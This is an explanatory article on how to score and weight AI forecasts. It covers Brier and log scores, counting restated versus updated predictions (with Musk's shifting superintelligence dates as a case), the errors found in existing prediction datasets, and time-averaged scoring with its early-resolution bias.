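# Repeated and correlated predictions: how to score and weight sources of AI forecasts

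## Background: sources of AI forecasts and how they are scored

An AI forecast is a statement about what artificial intelligence will be able to do, or how it will affect the economy and society, by some future date. Governments, companies and researchers plan around such forecasts, so they need to know how accurate each forecaster has been and how much to believe when several forecasters agree. Both judgements depend on counting predictions, which is difficult because forecasters repeat and revise them, answer many questions that depend on the same thing, and read one another's forecasts.

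### Who forecasts AI, and in what form

The best-known forecasters run AI companies. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said at the beginning of 2025 that the company might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium Prize Problem, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes.

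AI researchers mostly give their forecasts in surveys. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports on the largest series of these surveys, which had 352 respondents in 2016, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), with more than 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, people who forecast very accurately in earlier tournaments, mostly about geopolitics.

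Platforms such as Metaculus collect forecasts from the public on a shared list of questions and publish a running summary of the answers. Scenario authors describe one detailed course of events, with dates and figures. The best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, came out in April 2025. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the same team, estimates that real progress has run at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. AI systems are the newest source of forecasts. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten of Metaculus's professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots and found that the humans' lead was too small to distinguish from chance. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, judges that AI forecasters match or beat top humans on traditional questions.

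The word "source" covers all of these: a person, an organisation, a survey, a platform or an AI system.

Sources state their forecasts as bare claims, dates or probabilities, and forecasts about the Millennium problems have taken all three forms. Hassabis made a bare claim with no probability, and his "might" makes it hard to refute. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 gave dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that their median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054. The handful of forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had a median of December 2035. LEAP's experts gave probabilities, with a median of 20.4% for 2030. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations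 of fluid flow. Todd writes that the solution seems to succeed but that formal validation could take several years.

A forecast date is easy to convert into probabilities. The Metaculus forecast with a median of December 2035 gave the event a 50% chance of happening by then, and a 26.5% chance of happening before 2030. Converting a claim made without a probability takes guesswork, so public scorecards such as the State of AI Report's grade these claims as hits, partial hits or misses.

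### From a forecast to a score

To score a forecast, someone must first turn it into a question that specifies an event, a deadline, and a rule for deciding the answer. The decided answer is called the question's resolution, and in most of the examples that follow it is Yes or No.

A forecast's score can depend more on the question's resolution rule than on the event. LEAP asked for the probability that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2027, 2030 and 2040, and it counted a problem as solved only once the Clay Mathematics Institute recognised the solution. The institute's *Millennium Prize Rules* require at least two years to pass after publication. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, noticed this and gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The September 2026 proof cannot meet the two-year condition before September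 2028, so Mayland's 2% will earn a nearly perfect score even if the proof turns out to be correct. The proof might not count by 2030 either, because the institute took seven years to recognise the only earlier solution, that of the Poincaré conjecture.

The Brier score is the commonest way to grade a probability. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for Yes and 0 for No:

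Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 100% for something that does not happen scores 1, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Some sources add the squared errors for Yes and No, which doubles every score, as scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules* explains, so scores from two sources are directly comparable only if both use the same version. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) quotes figures from October 2025 in which superforecasters averaged 0.081 on ForecastBench, a standing test of forecasting skill, and the AI model GPT-4.5 averaged 0.101.

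The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the source gave to what happened. Higher log scores are better. A source that gave the outcome 100% scores 0, and any lower probability gives a negative score.

A survey of AI forecasters supplies a small worked case. At the start of 2025 the AI Digest, a website, asked its readers whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models in several areas during the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the median forecasts and the resolutions. Three of the questions resolved Yes, and the scores follow from the definitions above:

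| Would OpenAI raise its risk rating for… | Median forecast | Outcome | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | Yes | 0.16 | −0.51 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 30% | Yes | 0.49 | −1.20 |
| Model autonomy | 65% | Yes | 0.12 | −0.43 |
| Average | | | 0.26 | −0.72 |
| Average for someone who says 50% each time | | | 0.25 | −0.69 |

By either measure, the median forecast scored slightly worse than a forecast of 50% on every question, because one bad miss outweighed two forecasts on the right side of 50%. A fourth question, about AI's powers of persuasion, could not be resolved or scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

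Scoring rules square the error or take a logarithm because the simpler rule, which scores a source by the probability it gave to the outcome, rewards exaggeration. Under that simpler rule, a forecast of 80% scores 0.8 if the answer is Yes and 0.2 if it is No. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows the problem with a die. The true chance of rolling a six is about 17%, but a forecaster who says so averages 0.72, while one who says 5% averages 0.80. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) lists the same rule in a form where lower scores are better, as "absolute loss", the distance between forecast and outcome.

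A scoring rule is proper if a source gets its best expected score by stating what it believes. Suppose a source believes an event has an 80% chance. The next table gives its expected score, calculated from that belief, for four forecasts it might give.

| Stated probability | Simple rule (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.62 | 0.170 | −0.526 |
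| 80% | 0.68 | 0.160 | −0.500 |
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.170 | −0.545 |
| 99% | 0.79 | 0.196 | −0.929 |

A source that believes an event has an 80% chance should report a probability as close to 100% as possible under the simple rule, but should report 80% under the other two. For the Brier score, a source that believes p and reports q has an expected score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The choice of q affects only the first term, which is smallest when q equals p.

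The two proper rules differ mostly in how they penalize confident mistakes. The Brier score can't get worse than 1, but the log score has no lower limit. Under the log score, a source that moves from 99% to 99.9% raises its score by 0.009 if it is right and lowers it by 2.3 if it is wrong. A source that gave 0% to something that then happened scores minus infinity. Metaculus avoids this by accepting only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%.

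### Scoring and aggregation

Scoring uses resolved questions to determine how much credit a source has earned. Aggregation combines current forecasts from several sources to determine what to believe about an open question. People often treat these as the same task because a good record is a reason to give a source more weight, but the credit a source has earned can differ from the weight it should get in a current forecast.

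Metaculus both scores individual forecasters and combines their forecasts. Its Peer score compares a forecaster's log score with those of everyone else on the same question, and a positive score means the forecaster did better than the others on average. Its Community Prediction is a median of everyone's forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones. One can also score an aggregate, such as the medians in the OpenAI example, as if it were a single forecaster. The Community Prediction does better than most of the people whose forecasts go into it.

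If one forecaster is excellent and a second copies every number, the two have identical scores and, on their records alone, deserve equal trust. But the copy adds no information to an aggregate that already includes the original. A source with a middling record, on the other hand, may have information that all the others lack, and then it belongs in the aggregate even though its score alone would not justify including it. Adding sources does not always help. In Wilson's comparison, the ten best bots together finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, and a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 behind.

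### Four situations that are easy to confuse

A single source may restate the same forecast. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in October 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 to expect it in late 2026 or early 2027, and in January 2026 Amodei again spoke of one to two years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes the January 2026 statement as reaffirming the October 2024 one, though taken literally the dates had moved slightly later. Counting these statements as three forecasts would enter a single outcome in the record three times, so the record would partly measure how often Anthropic's leaders repeat their forecast.

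**One source updates a forecast.** In mid-2025, LEAP asked its panel how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale of technological importance, and it asked again nine months later. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that, among those who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The second answer adds new information, which a restatement would not. Counting both answers in full, as if they came from separate panels, pulls the current estimate back toward the panel's old view. The older answer should still affect the panel's score for the time it stood, and a time-averaged score weights it accordingly.

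**One source can make many forecasts that depend on the same judgement.** Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. Todd also expected 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the same date, and AI had reached 53% a year early. By Todd's own account, much of the error came from one judgement about whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. This was unclear in early 2025, and Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. Scoring these forecasts as independent makes that one judgement look like many separate failures, or like many successes if it had gone the other way.

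**Many sources share evidence or a model.** Mayland's 40% for a Millennium problem by 2030 rested more on Hassabis's remark than on anything else. If nine other panellists had relied on the same remark, anyone who treated the ten forecasts as independent would count that remark ten times and be far too confident. Sometimes forecasters borrow more directly. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, one of the three authors calculated from survey data that the boost AI gives to programmers doubles about every three and a half months, but assumed five months, partly out of deference to two other researchers.

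These situations overlap in practice. A company leader can repeat a forecast for years while other people build it into their own, so one opinion enters an aggregate more than once.

### What correlation means

Two things are correlated if knowing about one helps you predict the other. Tall people tend to weigh more, so height and weight are correlated. Statisticians measure correlation on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1 the two move together perfectly, at −1 they move in exactly opposite directions, and independent things have a correlation of 0.

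Correlation matters in two places in forecasting, and the first is the outcomes being forecast. AI systems that do well on one benchmark (a standard test of AI ability) tend to do well on others, and Epoch AI suggests that a single underlying capability may explain this. If two yes/no questions each have a 50% chance of Yes and are independent, both resolve Yes 25% of the time. If their correlation is 0.8, both resolve Yes 45% of the time, both resolve No 45% of the time, and they resolve differently 10% of the time.

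A source that gives 80% on both questions, when the right probability for each is 50%, has an expected Brier score of 0.34 per question whether or not the questions are correlated. But correlation makes its actual average depend more on luck. This overconfident source gets both questions right, and scores a very good 0.04, one time in four if the questions are independent and nearly half the time if they are strongly correlated.

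Errors can also be correlated across sources. If one source puts a probability ten points too high and another puts it ten points too low, their average is right. If both are ten points too low, so is the average, and adding more sources with the same error would not change it. The question on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks looks like a case of this. The AI Digest's readers gave it 30%, largely because they doubted that AI could give much help to people without expertise. Epoch AI notes that a separate study found superforecasters and biology experts making much the same underestimate. Agreement alone doesn't show that errors are correlated, since two well-informed sources may agree because both are right. Distinguishing the two cases requires comparing forecasts with outcomes over many questions.

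## What counts as one prediction

Scoring a source's forecasts across many questions requires a rule for what counts as one forecast. An executive who gives thirty interviews in a year may answer the same question thirty times, sometimes in the same words and sometimes with a new predicted date, and the scorer has to decide how many forecasts to count.

### Restatement, update and new prediction

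A forecast has an event, a deadline and a probability. Suppose that in January 2027 a source gives a 70% chance that an AI system will do a small firm's accounts without help by the end of 2028. If the source makes another forecast on the subject in June, how to record it depends on which of the three parts has changed.

| Forecast in June | What changed | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| 70% by the end of 2028 | Nothing | Restatement: no new entry |
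| 50% by the end of 2028 | Probability | Update: same question, new standing forecast |
| 70% by the end of 2030 | Deadline | New prediction, beside the one for 2028 |
| 70% for a large firm's accounts by the end of 2028 | Event | New prediction, beside the one for a small firm |

A restatement repeats the event, deadline and probability of a source's earlier prediction. An update changes only the probability. A new prediction changes the event or the deadline, so it could resolve differently from the earlier one.

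The source that now says 70% by 2030 has probably become less confident about 2028, since 70% for both deadlines would leave no chance of the event happening in 2029 or 2030. But the source hasn't given a new figure for 2028, and the record keeper shouldn't invent one, so the old 70% stands.

Some sources instead forecast when an event will happen. If a source changes its date before the old one has passed, the change is an update to the same prediction. For example, moving a median from 2028 to 2030 lowers the probability of the event by 2028 to below 50%. Once 2028 has passed without the event, the old forecast is scored and the later date counts as a new prediction.

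### Moving deadlines

Every year since 2024, Elon Musk has forecast that AI will be smarter than any human by the end of that year or the next. In March 2024, according to the Inquirer's *Elon Musk* (2024), he said it would probably happen in 2025. A month later, Morris wrote in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (2024) that Musk had "accelerated his forecast", though the date was still the end of 2025.

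Musk gave the next version in a talk on 17 June 2025, according to Founderboat's *Elon Musk CEO Tesla / SpaceX / xAI* (2025). *2025 in AI predictions* (Taylor) quotes him as expecting superintelligence that year or, if not, "next year for sure". In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos (World Economic Forum, 2026), he said it might come by the end of the year, and PPC Land's *Musk predicts AI will surpass all humanity by 2030 in Davos talk* (2026) gives his latest date as 2027. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a post from August, and *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (Mehta, 2026) reports another forecast from September.

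| Date | Musk's forecast | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | AI probably smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 | New prediction |
| April 2024 | The same | Restatement |
| June 2025 | AI smarter than any human at anything: possibly in 2025, "for sure" in 2026 | Update for 2025, new prediction for 2026 |
| January 2026 | AI smarter than any human: possibly in 2026, in 2027 at the latest | Update for 2026, new prediction for 2027 |
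| August 2026 | AI superhuman at anything digital by the end of 2027 | New prediction, because the event differs |
| September 2026 | AI ahead of humans in all fields by the end of 2027 or 2028 | New prediction, because the event differs again |

By early December 2026, only the deadline at the end of 2025 had passed. Taylor grades that one "mostly false" and adds that AI's uneven abilities make the forecast hard to judge. Musk therefore has one miss and several open forecasts on this subject.

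When a source keeps pushing back the date in a forecast, each version should count as a separate prediction, because keeping only the latest would erase the earlier misses. Suppose a source says in 2025, 2026 and 2027 that an event has an 80% chance of happening by the end of the following year, and it happens in 2028. The Brier scores are 0.64, 0.64 and 0.04, an average of 0.44. Keeping only the last forecast would give the source a score of 0.04, the same as a source that had named 2028 from the start. The three forecasts are correlated, because one slow year can make two of them wrong. That is a reason to give each less than full weight, but not to delete any.

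When a forecaster repeats the same wording, it is easy to miss that the deadline has moved. Musk has also forecast when AI will be smarter than all humans combined. In March 2024 he said by 2029, and at Davos in 2026 he said 2030 or 2031, "call it 5 years from now". In July 2026 the horizon was again five years (Ingham, 2026, *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*). A record keeper should convert such phrases to calendar dates on the day of the statement. "Within five years" is a different forecast each time someone says it, while "next year" in March 2024 and "the end of 2025" a year later would be the same one.

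How fast a deadline moves is also informative. Dan Luu, who graded the predictions of well-known futurists, tracks Ray Kurzweil's prediction that people's remaining life expectancy would start to grow by more than a year every year. In 2001 Kurzweil expected this within ten years, and by 2016 the date was 2029. The date had moved by 18 years in 15, so the event was further away in 2016 than in 2001. Musk's "end of next year" stays between one and two years away however often he repeats it. A source whose date moves by six months a year is also revising its forecast, but the forecast is converging on a date.

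### Other hard cases

Marcus argues that Musk's August 2026 forecast is the one from April 2024 with the date pushed back. But the wording also changed, which matters if some outcome would resolve the two versions differently. For example, an AI might reason better than any scientist but lose to a good teenage player at an unfamiliar video game. A judge could fairly call it smarter than any one human, but it would not be superhuman at everything digital. The August forecast is therefore a new prediction. Marcus's complaint is still partly right, because a new prediction should never replace the failed one in the record.

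The person doing the grading can also reword a claim. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and that people should stop training radiologists. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) lists this as a miss because the number of US radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That increase is relevant to Hinton's advice about training, but it doesn't settle whether the software reads scans better than radiologists do, since a hospital might buy excellent software and still hire radiologists. A careful record would list the forecast about performance and the advice about training as separate entries, each with its own rule for resolving it.

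A company and its chief executive often make the same prediction. Taylor's entries for 2027 include Anthropic's March 2025 forecast of powerful AI, and those for 2028 include Amodei's forecast that AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks is quite likely within two to three years. Separate entries are fine if Anthropic and Amodei each have their own record. But anyone counting how many sources expect such AI by 2028 should count the two as one source, because the same few people are probably behind both forecasts, and should treat the more recent statement as the current forecast. The two should be counted separately if the company's date came from a different process, such as a poll of its staff.

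Sources also drop forecasts without announcing it. Silence doesn't change the event, the deadline or the probability, so the forecast should stand until its deadline and then be scored. Otherwise a source could avoid having a miss counted by no longer mentioning the forecast before its deadline. A source that has changed its mind can publicly withdraw the forecast, which ends it from that day but keeps the earlier period in the record.

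### Why a restatement counts once

The case for counting a restatement once rests on four premises.

1. A source's record should measure how well its probabilities match what happens.
2. An event with a fixed deadline has one outcome, however often people discuss it beforehand.
3. Anyone who knows the source's probability and the outcome can work out the score of every restatement in advance, so restatements add no evidence about the source's accuracy.
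4. Counting them anyway gives a question more weight the more the source talks about it, and the source controls how much it talks.

If a record counts restatements as separate predictions, it measures repetition as well as accuracy, and the source can improve it without forecasting anything new. A correct prediction should therefore earn credit only once, however often the source repeats it.

The third premise is the most open to attack. Suppose a source gives an event a 70% chance, and a year of disappointing results then leads most forecasters to cut their figures to 40%. The source looks at the same results and says 70% again. This is a new judgement, based on new evidence. If the event happens, the source deserves credit for keeping its forecast when most others lowered theirs. If it doesn't, the second error is worse than the first, because the source ignored a warning. Luu criticises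 Kurzweil on similar grounds, for continuing to use the same method after most of its checkable predictions turned out false.

This is true, and the standing forecast already accounts for it. A standing forecast holds until the source changes it, so the source in the example stands at 70% throughout the period in which the others stand at 40%. If the event happens, the source gets a Brier score of 0.09 for that period and the others get 0.36. If it doesn't happen, the source gets 0.49 and the others get 0.16. The source would get the same scores if it had said 70% once and then kept quiet, because it is scored on the view it holds, however often it repeats it. The next section explains how to average scores over time into a single score.

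A restatement shows that the source still holds the view, which is otherwise hard to know about people who make predictions in interviews and never formally withdraw them. It makes sense to log the date of each restatement but give the restatement no weight in the score.

An example shows how much the choice can matter. Source A forecasts an event at 90% on 12 occasions, and the event happens. It also forecasts three other events at 80%, once each, and none of them happen. Source B forecasts the first event at 60% and each of the other three at 40%, making each forecast once.

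| | Source A | Source B |
|---|---|---|
| Event that happened | 90%, 12 times | 60%, once |
| Three events that didn't happen | 80% each, once | 40% each, once |
| Average Brier score per statement | (12 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.64) / 15 = 0.136 | 0.16 |
| Average Brier score per question | (0.01 + 3 × 0.64) / 4 = 0.48 | 0.16 |

A looks better than B when scored per statement, and stating its good forecast ten times is enough to overtake B. When scored per question, A is three times as bad as B and much worse than someone who says 50% to everything, which scores 0.25. Counting hits and misses creates the same distortion, because 12 of A's 15 statements came true but only one of its four predictions did.

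Repetition changes a source's average only when it repeats some forecasts more than others. If A had stated all four forecasts 12 times each, its average per statement would also be 0.48. In practice, sources are likely to favour themselves by repeating the forecasts that are going well, because those make good anecdotes for interviews. Luu found that poor predictors often pick out a few predictions that came true, or that sound as if they had, and use them to promote their next ones.

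Counting each question once removes only part of this bias, because frequent repetition also makes a forecast easier to find. Suppose a researcher compiling A's record has a 20% chance of coming across any given statement. The researcher has a 93% chance of finding the successful forecast, which A stated 12 times, but only a 20% chance of finding each failed forecast, which A stated once. The chance of finding none of the three failed forecasts is 51% (0.8³). Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the material in advance, such as everything a source said about AI in a given year, and searching all of it.

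### How existing records treat repeats

Public scorecards mostly give each claim one entry, however often the forecaster repeats it. In mid-August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger listed 12 forecasts, 5 of which had settled. The only hit was Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Musk's forecast for the end of 2025 has one row, though he made it in both March and April 2024. With so few settled forecasts, a second row for that miss would have cut the hit rate from 20% to 17%. Repetition still affects which forecasts are logged, because the editors choose "the loudest public predictions", and a forecast that someone repeats in every interview is louder than one they made once.

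The annual State of AI Report grades only its own predictions. Each has a named event, a threshold and a deadline about a year away, and the wording never changes after publication. Of 69 graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The published rules don't mention repeats, but the one-year deadlines largely prevent them, since a prediction carried over to the next report would have a new deadline and so be a new prediction. Predictions that come true after their deadline count as misses. In 2023 the report predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion on training a single model within a year, which happened only after the deadline. Repeating that prediction every year would have produced at least one miss before the hit, which is the right result for a moving deadline.

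Two versions of Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) show how the choice of unit changes the count. Counting every distinct statement gives 44 missed predictions by 30 people, while counting one representative prediction per person gives 29. The lists are a loose compilation, and neither total measures anyone's accuracy, because the lists include only misses.

Repeats are a bigger problem in datasets that cover decades, because some people in them made one prediction and others made several. The best-known collection comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then called the Singularity Institute, whose researchers gathered 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint when someone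 gave a range. Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 of the predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert. They found that 34% of the expert predictions and 39% of the non-expert ones put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and concluded that the two groups were indistinguishable.

That conclusion came from a spreadsheet error. According to Katja Grace in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the pair had apparently misread a column about how people reached their predictions as one about who was an expert. One clue was that Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks, Jürgen Schmidhuber, I. J. Good and Hans Moravec each appear at least once as an expert and at least once as a non-expert, so the study was partly comparing people with themselves. These entries made up only a little over 10% of the data, so they can't account for the whole result.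 A separate column marked restatements, and the study counted any of these without the "expert authority" label as non-expert predictions.

Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the error only because the data were public. When Armstrong regrouped the predictions by profession, 54% of those from researchers working specifically on general AI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, against 27% of those from other AI researchers.

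AI Impacts later cleaned the dataset and published its rules in *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. It removed entries that duplicated the same prediction from different publications, and predictions that the same person had made less than ten years apart. These and other edits, such as removing survey results, cut the dataset from 95 predictions to 65. The median forecast stayed at 2030, so the repeats and other discarded entries had hardly affected the typical forecast in this dataset. The mean moved from 2040 to 2046, mostly because of a few extreme values.

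The ten-year rule suits a dataset meant to show the spread of opinion, where each person should count roughly once, but it would be a bad rule for scoring. It would reduce all of Musk's forecasts since 2024 to one, and if the latest were kept, his incorrect forecast for 2025 would not be scored.

Removing repeats also doesn't correct for bias in who makes public predictions. AI Impacts compared the public statements in the dataset with surveys of similar people, and about half of the surveys gave later dates, by roughly a decade. People with startling views may be keener to announce them. Taylor acknowledges a similar bias in the yearly list, since people who make notable predictions about the near future tend to expect a lot from it.

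Choosing forecasters because they are famous for being right would bias a record the other way. Holden Karnofsky tried to avoid this when he commissioned the study he describes in *The track record of futurists seems fine* from Arb Research, a consultancy. He wanted people who had thought seriously about something like advances in AI and whose fame didn't depend on their having been right. He chose the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and Arb's researchers scored their predictions. Scorers need to choose statements with the same care as people, because a writer may return to a favourite idea in essays and interviews over forty years.

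The dispute over Kurzweil's record shows why a percentage of correct predictions is hard to interpret without the list it was based on. Luu traces an often-repeated figure of 86% to an article by Peter Diamandis, who counted 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct" because they were off by only a year or two. Luu then checked the Wikipedia list of predictions that Diamandis had cited and found 7% accurate. Strictness about dates explains little of the gap, since counting the 12 late predictions as misses would still leave 78%. Repeated predictions could not explain it either, because each success would have to appear about 80 times as often as each failure to turn 7% into 86%. Most of the gap must come from which claims Diamandis and Luu graded and how generously they read them.

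Software can misapply a sound rule. World Monitor, a site that publishes AI-generated forecasts about geopolitics and the economy, announced in July 2026 that its 32 scored forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.202. Its stated method kept every forecast at its original probability. On 7 October the site's founder, Habib (2026), added a notice to *We Grade Our Own Forecasts* saying that an audit had found errors and that the figures were unreliable. The software had counted some forecasts more than once, scored some at a later probability than the one first published, and recorded some outcomes without reading the data that decided them.

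A few duplicates can change the conclusion drawn from a record this small. Suppose five of the 32 entries had been second copies of forecasts that gave 5% to events that didn't happen. Without the copies, the average would be 0.239, hardly better than saying 50% every time. Scoring a later probability instead of the original treats an update as if it had been the forecast all along, which makes any source that moves toward the answer as the deadline approaches look more accurate than it was. Duplicates are easier to catch automatically than later probabilities, because no two scored entries should share a source, an event and a deadline.

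## Scoring a forecast that is restated or updated over time

A source that changes its forecast while a question is open gives several probabilities for one outcome. Forecasting platforms turn these into a single score by grading the forecast in effect at each moment and averaging the grades over the question's scheduled open period.

### Averaging over time

Metaculus illustrates the method with a question that is open for five days and resolves Yes. It uses its Baseline score, which is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability the source gave to the actual outcome. This rescaled log score is 0 for a forecast of 50% and 100 for a perfect forecast.

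| Day | New forecast | Standing forecast | Baseline score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | 0 |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | −32 |
| 3 | 70% | 70% | +49 |
| 4 | None | 70% | +49 |
| 5 | 80% | 80% | +68 |
| Average | | | +27 |

The source made no new forecast on day 4 but still earned 49 points, because its 70% forecast from the day before still stood. Day 1 scores 0, as if the source had forecast 50%, so any source that can beat 50% gains by starting early. The real scores weight each forecast by exactly how long it stands, so one that stands for an hour counts 1/24 as much as one that stands for a day.

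The Good Judgment Project, a research team that won a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, used a daily version of the same method from 2011 to 2015. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) describes the rules. The project carried each forecast forward from day to day, gave it a Brier score every day, and averaged the daily scores. For days before a forecaster's first forecast, it used the average score of the other forecasters in the same experimental group. In the five-day example, the source's Brier scores from day 2 onwards are 0.36, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.04. If the other forecasters averaged 0.25 on day 1, the source's score for the question is 0.166.

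Averaging over statements gives very different results. Suppose a source says 60% at the start of January, changes to 95% at the start of December, and says 95% twenty times before the event happens at the end of the year.

- Average per statement: (0.16 + 20 × 0.0025) / 21 = 0.01
- Average over time: (11 × 0.16 + 1 × 0.0025) / 12 = 0.147

The average per statement is nearly perfect, but the source held a mediocre forecast for eleven months and a very good one only in December, when the answer may have been obvious to everyone. Counting each distinct forecast once gives 0.081, which is still too favorable because it gives December as much weight as the other eleven months together.

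### Fixing the weights in advance

A time-averaged score is proper only if the weight of each day doesn't depend on what happens. Metaculus suggests treating each day as a separate question, with weights that are equal or at least decided beforehand. This is more difficult for a question such as "Will X happen by the end of next year?", which can resolve Yes on any day but No only at the deadline.

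Suppose a source thinks X has a 20% chance of happening at the end of the first year, a 20% chance of happening at the end of the second, and a 60% chance of not happening. Its honest forecast during the first year is 40%. Now suppose the scorer averages only over the time until the question resolves. If X happens at the end of the first year, the first-year forecast makes up the whole score, and otherwise it makes up half. The expected weight on the first-year forecast is then:

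- when the answer is Yes: 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × ½ = 0.3
- when the answer is No: 0.6 × ½ = 0.3

These are equal, so the source maximizes its expected score by saying 50%, although it believes 40%. The distortion is larger for questions that run longer. For a ten-year question with a 2% chance of resolving Yes at the end of each year, a source that believes 20% maximizes its expected score by saying 42% in the first year.

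The remedy is to keep the days after an early resolution in the average. Metaculus scores each of those days as 0 and calls this score truncation. In the two-year example, the first-year forecast then has half the weight whatever happens. The expected weights become 0.2 for Yes and 0.3 for No, and the best forecast is 40% again. Truncation can give a good forecast a low score. A source that says 90% on a one-year question scores 85 on each day the question is open if the answer is Yes, but if the event happens after three months, its average over the year is only 21.

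### Questions that resolve early

Early resolution also affects which questions are in a source's record. Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking and Beyond*, written in September 2024, describes an imaginary ten-year tournament with 100 questions of the form "Will X occur before 2034?". Each has a 20% chance of resolving Yes, spread evenly over the ten years. A perfect forecaster opens with 20% on every question and an over-optimistic one opens with 50%. Their average Brier scores, using those opening forecasts, are:

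| Questions scored | Perfect forecaster | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| After one year: about 2 Yes, 0 No | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| After five years: about 10 Yes, 0 No | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| After ten years: about 20 Yes, 80 No | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The optimist leads for nine years because the 80 questions that will resolve No are all still open. Metaculus solves this by leaving a question out of the comparison until its scheduled resolution date, even if the answer is already known.

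The same bias affects forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people. Suppose one source gives a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2035 and another gives 10%. If AGI arrives in 2028, the question resolves and the second source gets a bad score, but if it hasn't arrived by then, the question stays open and the second source gets no credit. Until the end of 2035, a record of resolved questions can therefore only count against the second source.

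A score that takes nine years to arrive is little use to anyone deciding whom to believe now. It is better to ask each source for the probability of AGI by the end of 2026, by the end of 2027, and so on for every year. One of these forecasts reaches its deadline each year, so a scorer can grade a source every January without favouring either side.

Todd's scorecard from October 2026, which found that almost everyone had underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress, included forecasts for the end of the year. Because the best score on a benchmark can't fall, forecasts it had already passed were certain to be too low, while higher forecasts still had two months to come true. This biases the scorecard toward finding underestimates, but probably only slightly, because so little time remained and some of the misses were so large.

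Another way to grade a dated forecast is to compare the actual pace of change with the predicted pace. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared how far various measures of AI had moved with the movement predicted in their scenario for that date. This method counts slow measures as well as fast ones, so it doesn't favour early successes. But the result depends on the weights. Averaging by category put progress at 58–66% of the predicted pace, while across individual predictions the mean was 75% and the median 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower range. Anyone repeating this exercise should choose the method before seeing the data.

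### Which forecast to score

When sources have given more than one forecast each, the scoring method can change which source ranks higher. Besides time-averaging, a scorer can use a spot score, which grades the forecast standing at a moment fixed in advance, or grade only each source's first or last forecast.

Suppose a question is open for ten months and resolves Yes. A pundit says 60% at the start and never returns to the subject. An updater says 50% for four months, 70% for the next four and 95% for the last two. A latecomer says 95% at the start of the final month. Their Brier scores are:

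| Scoring method | Pundit | Updater | Latecomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-averaged, with missing months counted as 50% | 0.160 | 0.137 | 0.225 |
| Spot score at the end of month 1 | 0.160 | 0.250 | None |
| First forecast | 0.160 | 0.250 | 0.003 |
| Last forecast | 0.160 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
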